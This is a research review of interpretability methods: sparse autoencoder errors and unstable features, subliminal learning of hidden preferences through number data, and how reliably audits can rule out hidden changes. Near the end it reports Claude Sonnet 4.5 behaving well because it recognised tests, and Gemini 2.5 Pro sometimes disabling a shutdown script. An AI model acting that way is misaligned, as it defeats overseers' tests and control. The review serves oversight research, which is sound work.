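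Later layers can also amplify a small error. If the error is (0, 0.1) and a later component has the readout vector (1, 50), the error adds 5 to that component's result.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks. It measured how well the effects of changing features separately explain the effect of changing them together. The SAEs' fraction of variance unexplained was almost unrelated to errors about the sign of the joint effect, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. The study's own measure correlated with these errors at 0.27 to 0.43, though some correlation was expected because that measure also comes from interventions on features.

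In a separate steering test, adding up the effects of individual features left an estimated residual of 0.64, and including interactions between pairs reduced it to 0.39. Even someone who has labelled every feature may therefore be unable to predict what several of them do together.

Engels and colleagues describe a study in which SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work found that this excess disappeared when the errors were compared with the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. The errors probably resemble real content more than noise, which makes them harder to ignore.

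Circuits built from SAE features depend on the error too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which calculates the error on the original prompt and adds it back as a fixed term. The model then produces exactly its normal output, although nobody has explained what the error contributes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that about 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, but the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

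Attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt, have another gap, according to the review. They keep the model's attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. This is a serious gap for studying continued training, because GPT-2's pathway for recalling new facts formed partly through changes in its attention heads.

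### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one test, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model really uses.

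The features that differ between runs may not matter much individually. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. Unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect on their own. However, groups of unstable features often spanned subspaces that did reappear. In those cases, the SAEs represented the same small region of activation space with different features.

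The features that seem most important are a troubling exception. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

They trace this to the dominant direction, which several features often reconstruct together. For example, features contributing (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −0.5), with a sideways part of −0.5 that is no longer cancelled. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each feature caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did. A feature can therefore look essential because of how one SAE happened to divide the activation.

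Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, and adding it back afterwards, largely solved this problem. In the affected models, the share of top features with a match in another run rose to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, it remained at 44–68%. The exception doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, because it has a specific cause and involves only a small group of features.

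Even a feature that appears in every run may not be a true one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the known features had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the known features. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more active than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. The SAEs mostly found the frequent features, but continued training on a narrow subject may add or change rare ones.

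### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers can't always avoid these problems by checking the training data instead of the model. One exception is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues found and named in 2025. The cat-loving model from the earlier tests of fine-tuning traces is an example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

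1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" in its system prompt.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

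The student often names the teacher's animal, although nothing about animals appeared in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models.

They also found that transfer generally failed when the teacher and student had started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, a student that learns to imitate a teacher with the same starting weights also becomes more like it in other respects.

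A model with two weights can illustrate this. Its output on number prompts is *w*₁ + *w*₂, its preference for cats is *w*₁, and both weights start at 0. The teacher has learned to prefer cats and now has weights (1, 0), so its number output is 1. The student still has the starting weights, so its number output is 0. One gradient step on half the squared difference between these outputs, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the student's weights to (0.1, 0.1). This brings its number output closer to the teacher's but also raises its preference for cats to 0.1. If the preference were *w*₁ − *w*₂ instead, the same step would leave it at 0.

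### Is a shared starting point necessary?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used small Pythia models and repeated the experiment with many training settings. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

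| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The median rise is in percentage points over the matched control. Sharing a starting point clearly made transfer stronger, but some transfer occurred without it, even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. In Pythia, though, the strongest results between different models often came after long training that had also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

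When Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on its number lists, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This training gives the student more information, including the teacher's probabilities for animal words. In a version that kept only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

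*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it turns a preference into number patterns. A student would then need nearly the same internal structure to recover the preference from those patterns. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing other kinds of training text can destroy the effect. But it can't explain every case, because Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models.

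Another experiment replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its replies. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo, so the order or combination of the numbers probably matters more in OLMo.

### How the preference gets across

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single direction in the residual stream. They calculate one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

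*v*(teacher) = average of [*a*(with the instruction) − *a*(with a neutral prompt)]

*v*(student) = average of [*a*(student) − *a*(original model)]

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. When Blank and colleagues steered the original model with the student's vector, it showed the preference without any training. They removed more than half of the preference from the trained student by resetting its value along that vector to the original model's. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student.

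The proposed mechanism is a shift in activations, similar to the constant vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues found in other fine-tuned models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. Across 16 animals, whenever steering the original model with an animal's vector failed to change its preference, the student didn't learn to prefer that animal either.

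This would also explain why transfer between models is usually weak, since the same direction can affect numbers in a way specific to one model. For example, steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The role of LoRA is still in dispute. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a middle LoRA rank, which limits how complex the weight change can be, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. So LoRA isn't required in every model, though it seems to make the effect much easier to produce in some.

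### Why reading the data is not enough

A person reading the filtered lists would have no reason to suspect a preference for cats. The lists alone don't determine the result, because the same numbers can affect one student strongly and another hardly at all. Someone checking the data would also need to know which model will train on it.

Testing the teacher only partly shows what a student will learn from it. In experiments using next-token probabilities, Tang and colleagues changed where a teacher's training documents stated its preference. Moving the statement from the end to the start left the teacher about equally biased but substantially reduced how much the student learned.

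Testing the student's behaviour can miss the change as well. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of the student's replies mentioned wolves. The share fell to 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An evaluator who used only Qwen's prompt would probably have concluded that the training had no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits similar to the teacher's can also become more likely, so a test for one exact answer can miss part of the effect.

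The trained model contains evidence that a reader of the data would not see. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits without using the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA weight changes with directions for words in the original model. It also cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by optimising a prompt, so the data do contain a signal, but reading the numbers doesn't reveal it. Checking the data is still worthwhile for problems a reader can recognise, such as bad medical advice.

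Inspecting the model can also miss changes. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data can remove the trace that fine-tuning leaves in activation differences on unrelated text, and a small preference spread over many directions might go undetected.

### Finding a change and ruling one out

Showing that something is present takes much less evidence than showing that nothing else changed. If steering along one direction produces a behaviour and steering equally strongly along random directions doesn't, the model can turn that direction into that behaviour. This conclusion can be sound even if most of the activation remains unexplained. Further tests can show whether the model normally uses the direction this way.

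Ruling out other changes is a claim about the unexplained part. It depends on how often the method would have found a change if there had been one. Suppose 1,000 models have been through continued training and 100 of them have a hidden change of some kind. A method with no false alarms catches 80% of these, leaving 20 affected models among the 920 with a clean result, or 2.2%. If the method catches only 30%, it leaves 70 among 970, or 7.2%. For a prior probability *p* and a detection rate *s*,

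probability of a change after a clean result = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*)

A clean result from the weaker method therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to 7.2%. If the method also wrongly flagged 20% of the unaffected models, as one that flags unrelated features might, a clean result would lower the probability only to 8.9%.

Nobody knows *s* for the changes that matter most. Researchers estimate it by planting known changes in test models and counting how many the method finds. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten of its test models, but with only ten tests, the true rate could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. The estimate also applies only to changes like the planted ones, which were narrow, deliberately trained quirks. These are probably easier to find than a weak side effect of training on millions of varied documents.

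The rate also depends on what counts as finding a change. The GPT-5 investigator in the earlier fine-tuning experiments identified the broad aim about three times as often as the details. If it found nothing, that would therefore do much less to rule out training on a specific false claim about oven temperatures than to rule out training on baking in general.

Using several methods helps only if they miss different changes. If two methods each detect 30% of hidden changes and their failures are independent, together they miss 49%, and two clean results leave a 5.2% probability of a hidden change. If both miss the same changes, the second clean result adds no information and the probability stays at 7.2%. Two SAEs of different sizes may be close to the second case, since they tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

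### Are partial tools enough?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, that partial tools can be useful if researchers test them on the right tasks. The team recommends "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others try to discover it.

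The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and came to regard reconstruction error as a poor guide. They could lower the error, but couldn't say how much was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers based on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

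*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example of why methods should be judged by concrete results. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than an ordinary steering vector for this. The researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to show that the 0% was misleading. But the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%.

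The team did not always need internal evidence. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and when the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

One reader of the DeepMind post objected that large parts of the field no longer try to solve misalignment, and that a focus on near-term impact discourages basic discoveries. The discussion of *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the post's position, includes the argument that researchers will keep whichever methods score best on a metric, even if they add little understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception,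 and it doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop.

The strongest reason to want a fuller account is to be able to rule a change out. If some concepts have no single direction, as the counterexamples reported by Sharkey and colleagues suggest, a search for directions may miss them even if it performs well on planted examples that do have one. A complete description of the model's computation would avoid this problem because it would leave no unexplained part where a change could go unnoticed.

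Nobody has such a description for a large language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes VPD, an attempt to get closer by breaking a model's weights into simple parts. Researchers applied it to a model with about 67 million parameters and obtained 38,912 parts. They required that removing any combination of the parts marked unimportant for an input leave the output unchanged. But in a 320-step search, they found combinations whose removal changed it drastically. Parts that seem irrelevant one at a time may matter together, even in a model far smaller than the ones companies release.

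Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, developers will have to rely on partial tools and state how often those tools miss things. For now, the pragmatic approach has the better evidence that it can find particular problems, but its successes are much weaker evidence that a model has no others.

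### How developers use internal evidence

For many new models, developers publish a system card describing the tests they ran. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from June, explains how the company uses SAE features in this testing. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something concerning and look for important features that were active in it, such as features for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other transcripts for these features, or trace how the features influenced the reply.

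An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature values. Many of the features concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety. For the 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but it says such workarounds have had mixed success. Starting from a known incident also limits the search to the causes of something a person has already noticed, so it is more useful for confirming a problem than for ruling one out.

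The notes include a possible improvement by Der, Kamath and Thompson, who averaged activations over a whole conversation turn before training an SAE on them. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averaged activations concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

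Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. The averaged features were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten, with a success rate of 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary features. Averaging could also hide brief signals. If a trigger is active on one token in a 500-token reply, averaging shrinks it to 1/500 of its original size, and the SAE might leave it in the reconstruction error.
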